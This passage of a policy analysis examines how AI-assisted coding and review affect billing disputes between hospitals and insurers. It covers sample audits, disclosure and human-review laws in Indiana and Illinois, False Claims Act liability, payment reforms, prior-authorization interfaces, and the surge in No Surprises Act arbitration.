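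That second result is less useful to regulators than it sounds, because the search could edit the coder's own scoring formula, which an outside auditor can't do. The final version contains a huge penalty for any category well above the true one, which in effect removed the coder's tendency to upcode. One of the rule sets the search started from had also already eliminated upcoding. A hospital could still put a similar hard limit in its own coding software, and an insurer could ask for one in a contract.

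### Checking the code against the visit and the treatment

If software wrote the note for a visit, an audit that compares the bill with the note mostly shows whether the software was consistent. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recording of the visit with the signed note, to catch notes that have drifted toward what they call "chart-stuffing". They also want health systems to turn off automatic acceptance, so that a doctor has to review each diagnosis and billing element.

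Such audits could be small. Suppose independent coders check 200 random visits and find an unsupported diagnosis in 20 of them. The true rate is then probably between 6 and 14 percent, whether the health system had ten thousand visits that year or a million. Checking 200 visits at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours. If the contract let the insurer reduce all similar payments by the rate found in the sample, inflating claims would earn the health system nothing on average, even though nobody had checked most of them.

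A recording doesn't capture everything that makes a visit complex. A doctor may study a scan before the patient enters, or consider a dangerous diagnosis but not mention it, to avoid alarming anyone. Doctors could also learn to say things for the recorder, such as "your diabetes is stable, so we'll leave that alone," which takes three seconds and can support a higher billing code. Some patients would welcome the explanation, but the recording would then be weaker evidence of how much thought went into the visit. Patients may also object to anyone keeping the audio long enough for an audit.

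Comparing codes with treatment is easier, because the insurer often has both on the claim. A hospital with three times as many anemia diagnoses as other hospitals but no more transfusions deserves a closer look, like the Blue Cross plan's audit of one outlier. But the mismatch shouldn't decide payment by itself. If insurers paid for anemia only after a transfusion, some borderline patients might get blood they didn't need, so laboratory values would be a safer test.

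### What disclosure would let regulators see

Dai and colleagues also suggest that policymakers and large health systems require disclosure of AI-drafted text and certify documentation tools that meet quality standards. Mello and colleagues similarly propose requiring insurers to report which tools they used, how they used them and with what results.

For coding, the most useful disclosure would be attached to each claim. It could name the tool and state whether the software or the doctor first suggested each diagnosis. The insurers' studies of hospital coding couldn't separate hospitals with AI from those without it, and this disclosure would make that possible. Suppose a hospital bills for anemia in 1,000 stays, and software first suggested it in 700 of them. If 40 percent of the patients whose doctors raised the diagnosis were treated for it, but only 5 percent of those flagged by software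 were, a regulator would know to read the software-flagged charts first. If the two rates were close, the regulator could use the same data to clear the hospital.

A simple "AI used" label would be much less informative, because once nearly every hospital uses a scribe, nearly every claim would carry it. Insurers might also treat the label as a reason to pay less, which would encourage providers to hide their tools or avoid ones that correct real omissions. Sending the details to a regulator instead of the insurer would reduce that problem, but the regulator would need staff to analyze them.

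Insurers may struggle to describe their own systems. Mello and colleagues cite one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools and doubt that anyone can oversee that many properly. Only half of insurers have a process for deciding when to tell patients about AI.

States have started with disclosure by insurers. Indiana's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to refuse prior authorization or lower a billing code. A 2026 Louisiana bill would let patients who appeal obtain documents about the AI involved, and would bar AI from reviewing a refusal that AI helped make. Neither measure makes hospitals disclose AI-assisted coding. Disclosure lets doctors and patients know what to challenge, but it won't change an insurer's behavior if few of them challenge its decisions.

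### Laws that require a person

Many states have gone further and required human involvement. Alabama, Georgia, Maryland, Utah and Washington have each passed a law requiring a qualified person to be involved in an insurer's denials, according to Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026). Public Citizen, an advocacy group that follows such bills and offers states a model one, argues in its *Tracker* that AI has increased denials, which is plausible but unproven.

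Fewer laws deal with downcoding. HCC Buddy's *New state laws bar AI-only claim downcoding* (2026) lists two from 2026. Indiana's governor signed House Enrolled Act 1271 in March, and Illinois enacted the *Transparency in Downcoding Act* in July.

| | Indiana | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Downcoding rules take effect | July 2026 | January 2028 |
| When a person must be involved | Before a cut for medical necessity that rests only on an automated tool | In every cut |
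| What that person must examine | The patient's medical record | Information on the claim; the records too if the provider disputes the cut |
| Who can do it | Any employee or contractor of the insurer | Anyone at first; in a dispute, someone experienced in that type of care |
| Time to contest a cut | At least 180 days | At least 90 days |
| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | Exempt | Covered |
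| Human review of providers' claims | Required | Not required |

Both laws also forbid insurers to lower a code solely because of the reported diagnosis, and make them explain each cut.

Indiana's rule may have a gap because it applies to cuts "based on medical necessity". An insurer that downgrades a level 4 visit to level 3 could argue that it accepts the care as necessary and disputes only the code. Illinois's rule avoids that problem by covering every cut, but it doesn't require the first reviewer to open the medical record.

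Two other bills seem to have failed. Neither appears in HCC Buddy's August count, so apparently neither had become law by then. Missouri's *HB 1944* would have regulated downcoding by insurers. The last action that LegiList's *HB 1944* (2026) lists is a second reading on January 8. Indiana's *SB 173* (2026) would have barred AI as the "primary means" of refusing care, a stricter test than "sole basis", and let the state penalize improper downcoding.

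#### How much federal law leaves to the states

Much of the market falls outside these laws. Illinois exempts employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and Medicare Advantage is regulated mainly by the federal government. So an insurer could have a person review a cut for one patient but let software make the same cut for another.

Tahir and Norman report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that the Trump administration is also seeking to override state regulation of AI. But a president can't repeal a state law, and in June 2026 Physicians Practice described Congress as "still on the sidelines." State rules on AI in insurance may also be harder to override than other state AI rules, because a 1945 federal statute, the McCarran-Ferguson Act, generally protects state insurance laws from federal laws that don't specifically concern insurance.

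#### Does the reviewer change anything?

Human review can restrain an insurer because the reviewer may catch mistakes and because paying for the reviewer's time makes weak payment cuts unprofitable. Suppose software flags 100 visits, and lowering the payment for each one saves the insurer $40. If a reviewer who earns $48 an hour spends ten minutes on each file, the review costs $8 per visit.

| | Visits lowered | Insurer's gain after the cost of review |
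|---|---|---|
| No review, no appeals | 100 | $4,000 |
| Careful review, 30 cuts justified | 30 | $400 |
| Careful review, 15 cuts justified | 15 | −$200 |
| Ten-second approval of every cut | 100 | $3,987 |

With careful review, the insurer loses money unless at least 20 of the 100 flags are right, so it has a reason to improve its software. But neither state sets a minimum review time, and the law changes almost nothing if each approval takes ten seconds.

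No study seems to have tested whether these reviewers change outcomes, but the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Many insurers already had to have a medical professional review every denial, yet most appeals against Medicare Advantage denials succeeded. Patients probably appealed the strongest cases, but the results show that a second person with more information often reaches a different answer, and that the first review let many bad denials through.

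Mello and colleagues worry that insurers pressure reviewers to follow AI recommendations. Under their proposal, a medical professional would assess complex requests without an AI summary or a recommended denial, even if this saves less time. Insurers would have to attest that they used AI only for straightforward approvals.

An attestation is easy to sign, so a regulator might do better to test the reviewers. It could add files to their caseload that independent doctors have already agreed the insurer should approve, each with an AI recommendation to deny. If reviewers approved 90 percent of these files without the recommendation but only 50 percent with it, the insurer's human review would be too weak. Regulators could test hospital coders the same way, by planting diagnoses that the chart doesn't support.

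### Should the rules bind only insurers?

Illinois regulates only insurers, but Indiana also forbids providers from submitting a claim through an automated tool unless "a provider or other person involved in the development of the claim" has reviewed it. Neither HCC Buddy nor Physicians Practice mentions this clause in its account of the law. The clause is fairly weak, because a billing clerk could do the review without opening the patient's record. The law also doesn't require providers to disclose their use of AI.

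There are good reasons to be stricter with insurers. An insurer that wrongly refuses a treatment can harm a patient within days, while an inflated bill mainly costs money. The insurer also holds the payment, so a small practice that disagrees with an automatic cut has to spend time recovering the money. Hospitals argue that they already face enough rules. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to providers' legal, ethical and contractual duties to code correctly and to hospitals' own audits. It also accuses insurers of describing their members as sicker when Medicare sets the insurers' payments and healthier when a hospital's claim arrives.

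The case for binding both sides rests on the same facts about human review. At the hospital network described earlier, physicians left 80 to 90 percent of the scribe's text unchanged. If a quick approval is too weak a safeguard when an insurer cuts a payment, it is also too weak when a hospital adds a diagnosis. Hospitals have a duty to code correctly, but that did not stop the outlier from submitting its anemia codes, most of which failed the insurer's audit.

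One-sided rules also change who wins. In the earlier $1,000 contest, total spending fell from $500 to $165 when only the hospital had cheap AI, but the hospital won 91 percent of the time. A law that slows only insurers could similarly reduce paperwork while raising premiums. Insurers might respond by cutting payment rates across the board, which doesn't require reviewing individual claims.

Indiana shifts the balance further toward providers. They can appeal similar downcoded claims in batches "without restriction", so a clinic with 200 reduced visits could send one appeal. That is fair if a single faulty rule caused all 200 cuts, but it also makes weak appeals easier to file. For plan years that begin in 2027, insurers will have 180 days instead of two years to take back an overpayment. They may audit claims for up to three years, but after 180 days they can recover the money only if a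 court finds fraud or a hospital has agreed to a longer period. In the audit formula, an insurer that finds an inflated code in month seven usually can't take back g or charge a fine.

Stricter rules for insurers make sense before treatment, when a refusal can leave a patient without care. The argument for them is much weaker after treatment, when the two sides are disputing a bill. At that stage, a person should have to check the record whenever software adds or removes a diagnosis that raises the payment.

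### Liability for false claims and wrongful denials

The large penalties under the federal False Claims Act make occasional audits effective. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to a federal program can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 or more for each claim. A clinic that gained $40 by inflating the bill for a visit would owe about $14,120 if caught and found liable, so a one-in-350 chance of that would make cheating unprofitable.

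In practice the chance is hard to raise even that far, because the government has to show that the clinic knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth. AI can make this harder, because the vendor that designed the software, the hospital that chose its settings and the doctor who clicked "accept" can each say that someone else was responsible for accuracy. But software also leaves records. If a hospital's own tests showed that half of the suggested diagnoses lacked support and it kept billing for them, that would be strong evidence of recklessness. The law also covers those who cause a false claim, so vendors may be liable too.

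The threat of such penalties can discourage honest coding too, especially for diagnoses that doctors disagree on. The act protects government programs, so a private insurer that suspects inflated bills has to rely on its contracts or other fraud laws.

No False Claims Act case about a provider's AI-assisted coding seems to have been resolved yet. Insurers have faced recent enforcement over inflated diagnoses. The AHA cites Aetna's $117.7 million settlement with the Justice Department in March 2026 and a Massachusetts lawsuit filed in May, which accuses UnitedHealthcare of defrauding the state's Medicaid program of $100 million. The AHA doesn't describe either case as involving AI. Both show that authorities will pursue inflated diagnoses, but a settlement and an unproven accusation are little guide to how a court would treat a code that software suggested.

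Tahir and Norman report that patients have brought class actions accusing insurers of using AI to wrongly withhold care. The best known concerns nH Predict, a model that estimates how long patients need care after leaving the hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the model's predictions to cut off coverage too early. The company says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let claims for breach of contract go ahead but dismissed several others because federal Medicare law overrides them.

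Lawsuits like this could deter insurers from adopting carelessly built models, but they take years and help few patients in time. Laws requiring human review may also make these lawsuits harder to win. If a doctor signed each denial, the insurer can argue that the doctor made the decision, and the patient then has to show that the doctor merely approved what the software recommended. Records of how long each doctor spent on a file, and how often that doctor disagreed with the software, would help a court decide who is right.

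## Can new payment rules or shared systems remove the reason to fight?

Payment rules can reduce what a party gains by winning a dispute, but they usually underpay somebody. Shared systems can settle disputes over missing paperwork, but not over whether a patient needs the care. Limits on the dispute process can fail badly. For example, federal arbitration of out-of-network bills charges a filing fee, allows only one round and ends in a binding decision, yet in 2025 it drew more than 100 times as many cases as the government had forecast.

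### Cutting prices when codes rise

An insurer can offset a general rise in coding without reading charts. If average coded severity rises 5 percent and the patients haven't changed, the insurer divides every rate by 1.05, a cut of about 4.8 percent that returns total spending to its old level. A hospital whose coding rose by the average amount breaks even, but one whose coding didn't change loses about 4.8 percent, which is the harm to late adopters described earlier.

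The cut restores the insurer's budget but barely weakens each hospital's incentive to code more. If one of 20 equal hospitals raises its coding by 5 percent, the average rises by only 0.25 percent. The insurer then cuts everyone's rates by 0.25 percent, and the hospital still gains 4.7 percent.

Medicare made this kind of correction after October 2007, when it began sorting hospital stays into the present severity tiers. It expected hospitals to record more complications, so it planned payment cuts totalling 4.8 percent over three years. Its analysts then ran the same claims through both the old groups and the new ones. Sicker patients would raise payments under both, so the analysts attributed any extra increase under the new groups to coding. They estimated that coding had added 5.4 percent to payments by 2009. But Congress had already softened the first cuts, and it later ordered Medicare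 to recover $11 billion from hospitals between 2014 and 2017. The whole correction took about ten years. The same test wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, because the payment groups didn't change when hospitals installed it.

Medicare Advantage cuts every private plan's risk scores by the same 5.9 percent, however thoroughly the plan searches its members' charts. The government's change to the payment formula did more to weaken the incentive to search. The new formula dropped many diagnoses and pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, so a plan gains nothing by moving a member from one to the other. Dai and colleagues expect such corrections to deepen if AI speeds up the recording of diagnoses.

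Participants in PHTI's 2026 workshop generally supported lower prices as a response to AI-driven billing. "The cost will explode unless we bring prices down," one person from a health plan said. In the near term, PHTI suggests adjusting prices for level 4 and level 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly rises, and for some hospital groups. That would spare clinics that never changed their coding. But it would penalise a clinic that had just corrected years of under-documentation, and leave alone one that had always inflated its bills. If the trigger were a 5 percent rise in a year, a vendor could set its software to keep the increase to 4 percent.

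For the longer term, PHTI suggests that payers revalue services to reflect how AI changes the time and effort they take. If the time savings are as small as PHTI estimates, they alone would not justify much of a cut in payment.

A payer could also shrink the gap between levels. Suppose a level 3 visit pays $100, a level 4 visit pays $140, and doctors bill half their visits at each level. Cutting both prices by 4.8 percent leaves a gap of about $38. If the payer instead sets the prices at $112.50 and $127.50, it spends the same as it did before the cut, but the gap falls to $15. In the earlier example where opening a dispute cost each side $5, neither side would fight over less than $20. But a doctor who sees mostly complicated patients loses $12.50 on each level 4 visit and has a reason to prefer simpler patients.

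### Paying for patients instead of codes

Under capitation, a provider receives a fixed amount for each patient, whatever care the patient gets. Suppose a clinic receives $50 a month for each patient. Nobody needs to argue about whether a visit was level 3 or level 4, because the payment is the same either way.

But every visit now costs the clinic money and brings in no extra revenue. If a visit costs $80 to provide, the clinic makes $440 on a patient who comes twice a year and loses $200 on one who comes ten times. It can improve its finances by keeping people healthy, delaying visits they need or discouraging sick people from joining.

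Payers usually try to prevent the last of these by paying more for sicker patients. If they measure sickness by recorded diagnoses, recording more codes raises payment again, as it does in Medicare Advantage. Age and past laboratory results are harder to inflate, but a formula based only on them would miss some of the illness that makes patients expensive.

A global budget sets a hospital's revenue for the whole year in advance, as Maryland has done since 2014. The hospital earns nothing extra that year by adding a diagnosis such as anemia to a chart, though it does gain by avoiding admissions, including ones patients need. The two sides still have to agree on next year's budget, and if that depends on this year's coded severity, adding diagnoses will raise the hospital's revenue a year later. Even so, one negotiation a year should cost less than thousands of separate disputes.

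PHTI's participants also raised the possibility that providers could accept a lower price in exchange for skipping prior authorization altogether. In a hypothetical case, a hospital requests 100 scans at $1,000 each, and review costs the insurer $45 and the hospital $25 per request. If review would stop five of the scans, it costs the insurer $4,500 and saves it $5,000. Dropping review would therefore leave the insurer $500 worse off but save the hospital $2,500 in paperwork, so any discount between $5 and $25 a scan would make both better off.

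Cheaper review can undo that bargain. If AI cuts the insurer's cost to $10 a request, the insurer gives up $4,000 by dropping review and needs a discount of at least $40. The hospital saves only $25 in paperwork, so it may refuse. The bargain also fails if doctors order many more scans once nobody reviews their requests.

### Publishing the rules

A federal rule requires many insurers to have a software interface for prior authorization running by January 1, 2027. A provider's system can use the interface to check whether a service needs approval, get a list of the required documents and receive the decision. According to PHTI, the rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, the children's insurance program and plans on the federal marketplace. It doesn't cover employers' plans. The rule also requires insurers to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days.

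In June 2025, more than 50 health plans voluntarily pledged to require approval for fewer services, explain their decisions better and, by 2027, answer at least 80 percent of complete electronic requests in real time. The last pledge excludes requests that are incomplete or not electronic. If 40 of every 100 requests are electronic and 30 of those are complete, an insurer can meet the target by answering 24 of the 100 in real time. That share should grow if the new interface moves more requests online.

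Clear rules can reduce the effort that goes into a dispute, since both sides spend less on it when the facts plainly favor one of them. Clear rules also let a hospital drop a request that was bound to fail.

The interface helps most with requests that lack a document or contain a wrong policy number, and helps little when the insurer and the doctor disagree about what the patient needs. An investor at the workshop pointed out that the federal standards govern how insurers exchange information but leave each insurer free to define medical necessity differently. Participants thought real convergence would require restructuring how insurers set their criteria.

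Participants wanted insurers to publish their medical policies in a form software can read. This could also help hospital software write notes that meet a policy's requirements even when the patient doesn't. If a policy requires six weeks of physical therapy before a scan, the software can remind the doctor to ask about therapy, or it can insert a sentence saying the patient had it. The insurer could catch a false statement by looking for claims from a physical therapist. Published rules are therefore safest when they rely on facts that can be checked in records other than the doctor's note.

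### Deciding during the visit

Some companies want to complete the whole approval before the patient leaves. In PHTI's example, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy, but the insurer's guideline supports 12. The system shows the doctor the difference and that 12 sessions may qualify for immediate approval, and lists what the doctor would need to justify the other six.

Optum Rx, a UnitedHealth Group company that manages prescription-drug benefits, reported 88 percent fewer appeals and 68 percent fewer denials for missing information in a pilot with Cleveland Clinic. These are the company's own figures, and the 68 percent doesn't cover denials for other reasons. If missing information had caused 60 of every 100 denials and other denials hadn't changed, total denials would have fallen by about 41 percent.

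The drop in denials for missing information also can't fully explain the fall in appeals. Even if every appeal had concerned missing information, 68 percent fewer such denials would have cut appeals by only 68 percent at the old appeal rate. So either other denials fell too, or doctors became less likely to appeal a denial. A fall in other denials would be good news, but a lower appeal rate might not be.

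Highmark Health, which owns an insurer and hospitals, announced a similar project with the scribe company Abridge in August 2025. The project would combine the clinical note, the insurer's policy and the decision in one process. PHTI reports no results from it and considers such models too narrow to scale yet.

Who controls these systems matters because they can change what a doctor requests. Suppose a patient needs 18 sessions, but the system offers immediate approval for 12 and the doctor, who is running late, accepts. The insurer avoids paying for six sessions without denying anything, so the patient has nothing to appeal. Official statistics would show fewer denials even though the patient got less care. A system run by the provider's vendor could err in the other direction, by prompting the doctor to revise the request until it was approved.

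The companies that sell medical-records software may end up in control, rather than insurers or doctors, because a doctor can't use a rule that the software doesn't display. PHTI notes that these companies control most of the workflows that match requests to insurers' policies.

As a safeguard, a log open to both sides and a regulator could record what the doctor first requested, what the system suggested and what the doctor finally ordered. If requests for 18 sessions regularly became orders for 12, independent clinicians could check a random sample of those patients. The hospital should also be able to send a request to a person without losing its place in the queue.

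### What happened when arbitration became binding

The No Surprises Act, in force since 2022, protects privately insured patients from surprise bills for out-of-network emergency care. It also covers air ambulances and out-of-network doctors at in-network hospitals. *Five Problems With No Surprises Act Arbitration and How to Fix Them* (Duffy and White, 2026) says the law has largely worked for patients. The provider and the insurer must settle the price between themselves, and the law limits how they can dispute it.

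Blue Cross Blue Shield Healthcare Plan of Georgia's *Complaint* (2025) against HaloMD, a company that files disputes for providers, describes the early steps. The insurer pays or refuses within 30 days. The provider then has 30 business days to open negotiations, which last another 30 business days, and then four business days to start arbitration. Each side names a price, and the arbitrator must choose one. The loser pays the arbitrator. The side that started the dispute can't bring another against the same opponent over the same kind of service for 90 days.

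Lawmakers expected these features to encourage compromise, because an unreasonable offer should lose. Federal agencies forecast about 22,000 disputes a year. The table uses annual counts from CMS's *Interim Report on the Cooling Off Period* (2026) and a 2026 figure from Hoadley and Watts's *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs* (2026).

| Period | Disputes filed | Multiple of the forecast |
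|---|---|---|
| 2022, from mid-April | 200,184 | 9 |
| 2023 | 679,317 | 31 |
| 2024 | 1,463,868 | 67 |
| 2025 | 2,559,375 | 116 |
| First half of 2026 | 1.75 million | 159, against half a year's forecast |

Most claims still settle without arbitration. An insurers' survey that Duffy and White cite found that only about 6 percent of protected claims went to arbitration in 2024.

#### Who files and who wins

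Providers and facilities started 99.9 percent of disputes in the first half of 2025, according to CHIR's *The No Surprises Act IDR Process*. Three organisations, HaloMD and the staffing companies Team Health and SCP Health, filed about 38 percent of disputes in the second half, as CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* reports. Hoadley and Watts count each service within a dispute separately, which puts Radiology Partners first with 30 percent of the 2025 total. They found that many small local practices don't seem to use the process.

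Providers won 85 percent of decisions in the second half of 2025. When they won in 2025, the median award was 4.45 times the insurer's median in-network rate, one of the factors arbitrators must consider by law.

Insurers say they lose partly because they can't answer so many disputes in time, and a side that fails to respond loses by default. Anthem in Ohio says HaloMD filed 124 disputes against it on New Year's Eve in 2024 (Bannow, 2026, *How a Texas couple is getting rich off out-of-network medical bills*). HaloMD's head of external affairs called it "laughable" that insurers couldn't keep up. Defaults explain little of insurers' losses. They made up 17 percent of decisions in CMS's figures, and providers won 84 percent of the rest.

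Providers argue that they win because insurers start too low. Bannow cites a provider-funded report that found the median rates used in arbitration were below insurers' actual in-network rates in more than half of cases. That could explain many of the wins, but the medians would have to be far too low to justify awards above four times their value. Hoadley and Watts tested a more generous benchmark of twice the median rate, and their estimate of the system's 2025 cost fell by only about $2.3 billion, from $16.5 billion.

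The arbitrators' incentives may contribute. They earn a fee only for eligible disputes, and the provider gets the initial choice of firm. In late 2025, Island Peer Review Organization ruled for providers in 99.4 percent of its cases, and Medical Evaluators of Texas in 54.5 percent. A gap that wide is hard to explain by differences in the strength of their cases alone. The firms that favored providers most also received the most cases. In November 2026, federal agencies refused to recertify two of 17 firms, including Island Peer Review, according to CPR's *Feds Drop a Pair of No Surprises Arbitrators*.

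With odds like these, providers can gain by asking for more. Suppose the insurer offers $105 for a service and the provider asks for $445 with an 85 percent chance of winning. The provider's expected gain over the insurer's offer is $289. Asking for $600 would raise that expected gain as long as the provider still won more than about 58 percent of the time. Hoadley and Watts found no sign of a ceiling on the requests that arbitrators will accept.

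#### What the fight costs

Hoadley and Watts estimate the total cost from 2022 to 2025 at $22.4 billion. About $15.6 billion of that is awards above the median in-network rate, which are a transfer from insurers and their customers to providers. The rest is $4.2 billion in the two sides' own administrative costs and $2.7 billion in fees. The administrative costs and fees, roughly 30 percent of the total, are closer to waste, although some of the fees are arbitrators' profit. The $4.2 billion is a rough figure because it uses an early government estimate of $857 for every dispute, and a company that files thousands probably spends less on each.

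The Employee Benefit Research Institute estimated $8.39 billion for 2025, compared with Hoadley and Watts's $16.6 billion. It compared awards with insurers' initial payments plus the patient's share, left out administrative costs and excluded 27 extreme entries worth nearly $2 billion, according to Atta (2026), *No Surprises Act Arbitration Added $8.39B in 2025 Plan Obligations*. By that estimate, arbitration adds about 63 cents to every $100 of employers' health plan costs.

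Both estimates assume that insurers pay what they owe. *The never-ending No Surprises saga*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports a 2024 survey of emergency practices in which 24 percent of disputes remained unpaid or wrongly paid 30 days after the decision. The survey came from the practices' own association, but it shows that the two sides can keep arguing after a binding decision.

#### How much of this is automation?

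Large awards and cheap filing were enough to start the surge in cases without generative AI. In 2022 the process received nine times the number of cases forecast for a full year in under nine months, and ChatGPT wasn't released until that November.

Both sides now advertise AI for these disputes. HaloMD's *Who We Serve* mentions machine learning. Insurers have sued the company, alleging that it used AI to engineer fraudulent claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Health Insurers Target Consultant Over Surprise Billing Fraud* (2025). HaloMD denies wrongdoing. A federal court in California dismissed one insurer's case against HaloMD in April 2026, and a court in Florida dismissed a similar case against Radiology Partners a week later, according to *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

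On the insurers' side, the technology company Zelis sells a tool that challenges ineligible disputes and analyses how each arbitrator tends to rule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Zelis rolls out AI solution to help payers navigate No Surprises Act*. Daffodil Health sells another, which Fierce Healthcare's *Daffodil Health unveils AI-powered payer platform for managing NSA disputes* presents as a way to handle the growing volume. Handling that volume is a response to the other side's filings, but not necessarily to its AI. Many people still do this work too, and one mid-size health plan told Hoadley and Watts's sources that it had more than 400 employees on arbitration alone.

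### Why the limits didn't hold

In June 2026, the government's filing fee fell from $115 to $15 per side. CMS's *Federal Rule Takes Aim at Health Care Bureaucracy* (2026) presents the cut as a way to lower barriers. The cut was meant partly to help small and rural providers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Agencies Finalize Overhaul of No Surprises Act Dispute Resolution Process*. The agencies could also afford the reduction because so many parties were paying the fee. The law lets the fee cover only the cost of running the process, so a large number of disputes lowers the fee for later ones. The agencies expect the lower fee to increase disputes by about 30 percent, but they expect other parts of the rule to cut ineligible filings by at least half.

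The fee matters less than the option to combine claims. The table leaves out staff time and assumes that providers win 85 percent of the time, that a batch wins or loses as a whole, and that the arbitrator charges the loser $600 for one claim or $1,125 for a batch of 25.

| How the provider files | Expected fees per claim | Smallest gain worth pursuing, per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One claim, $115 fee | $205 | $241 |
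| One claim, $15 fee | $105 | $124 |
| Batch of 25, $15 fee | $7 | $9 |

Batching also saves arbitrators work, so banning it to discourage disputes would leave them with more to do. Duffy and White suggest that Congress allow higher or tiered fees. A fee that rose with the number of disputes a company filed would stay low for small practices, although a large filer could avoid the higher fee by splitting into smaller companies.

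Because the loser pays the arbitrator, an insurer with a 15 percent chance of winning expects to pay about $525 in fees on a single $600 case, so it should want to settle. But CMS reports that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer has previously paid out of network, so a generous settlement could become evidence against the insurer in later cases.

The 90-day limit on repeat filings hasn't clearly reduced disputes either. CMS found that about 11 percent of disputes begin after such a period has expired, which suggests that some providers wait for it to end. The two sides now also argue about the limit itself. Insurers object to 11 percent of disputes by saying the 90 days aren't over, and arbitrators reject about 4 percent for that reason. Highmark accuses HaloMD of refiling within days of a decision, sometimes the same day, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Highmark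 sues HaloMD, provider group over No Surprises ‘exploitation’*.

The Niskanen Center's *New data same problem No Surprises Act arbitration abuse persists* attributes the abuse to the lack of a benchmark that anchors awards. In October 2026, Representative Frank Pallone, a co-author of the No Surprises Act, introduced a bill to replace arbitration with a set rate based on the insurer's median in-network rates. Neither side would then have a reason to file, because there would be no award to win.

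If a rule set out-of-network payments at the insurer's median contracted rate, the two sides would probably fight over the median. Suppose an insurer pays five groups of doctors $80, $90, $100, $150 and $200 for the same service, so the median is $100. If it drops the two most expensive groups from its network, the median falls to $90, and it can pay those groups $90 as out-of-network doctors. A regulator could prevent this by basing the rate on an earlier year's contracts and adjusting it for inflation.

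A milder change would be to cap arbitrators' awards at 1.5 times the median rate. The most a provider could gain on a $100 service would then be $50, instead of the $345 in a typical award today. In the contest model, the two sides' spending would fall by the same proportion, about 86 percent.

These disputes concern the price of out-of-network care, while most billing disputes concern codes and medical necessity under a contract. A hospital and an insurer that wrote arbitration into their contract could avoid several of the act's problems by assigning arbitrators at random, paying them the same whatever they decide, and settling groups of similar disputes by deciding a sample.

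Suppose the hospital and the insurer disagree about 5,000 anemia codes. Arbitrating all of them at $600 each would cost $3 million, while arbitrating 100 chosen at random would cost $60,000. If the arbitrators upheld 60 of the 100, the insurer would pay the disputed amount on 60 percent of the 5,000, or 3,000 codes. The true share could be about 10 percentage points higher or lower, but both sides might accept that error to save money. As with sample audits, the hospital would have little reason to add weak claims. If it added 1,000 unjustified codes, the share upheld would fall to about 50 percent, and the insurer would still pay for about 3,000 of the 6,000.
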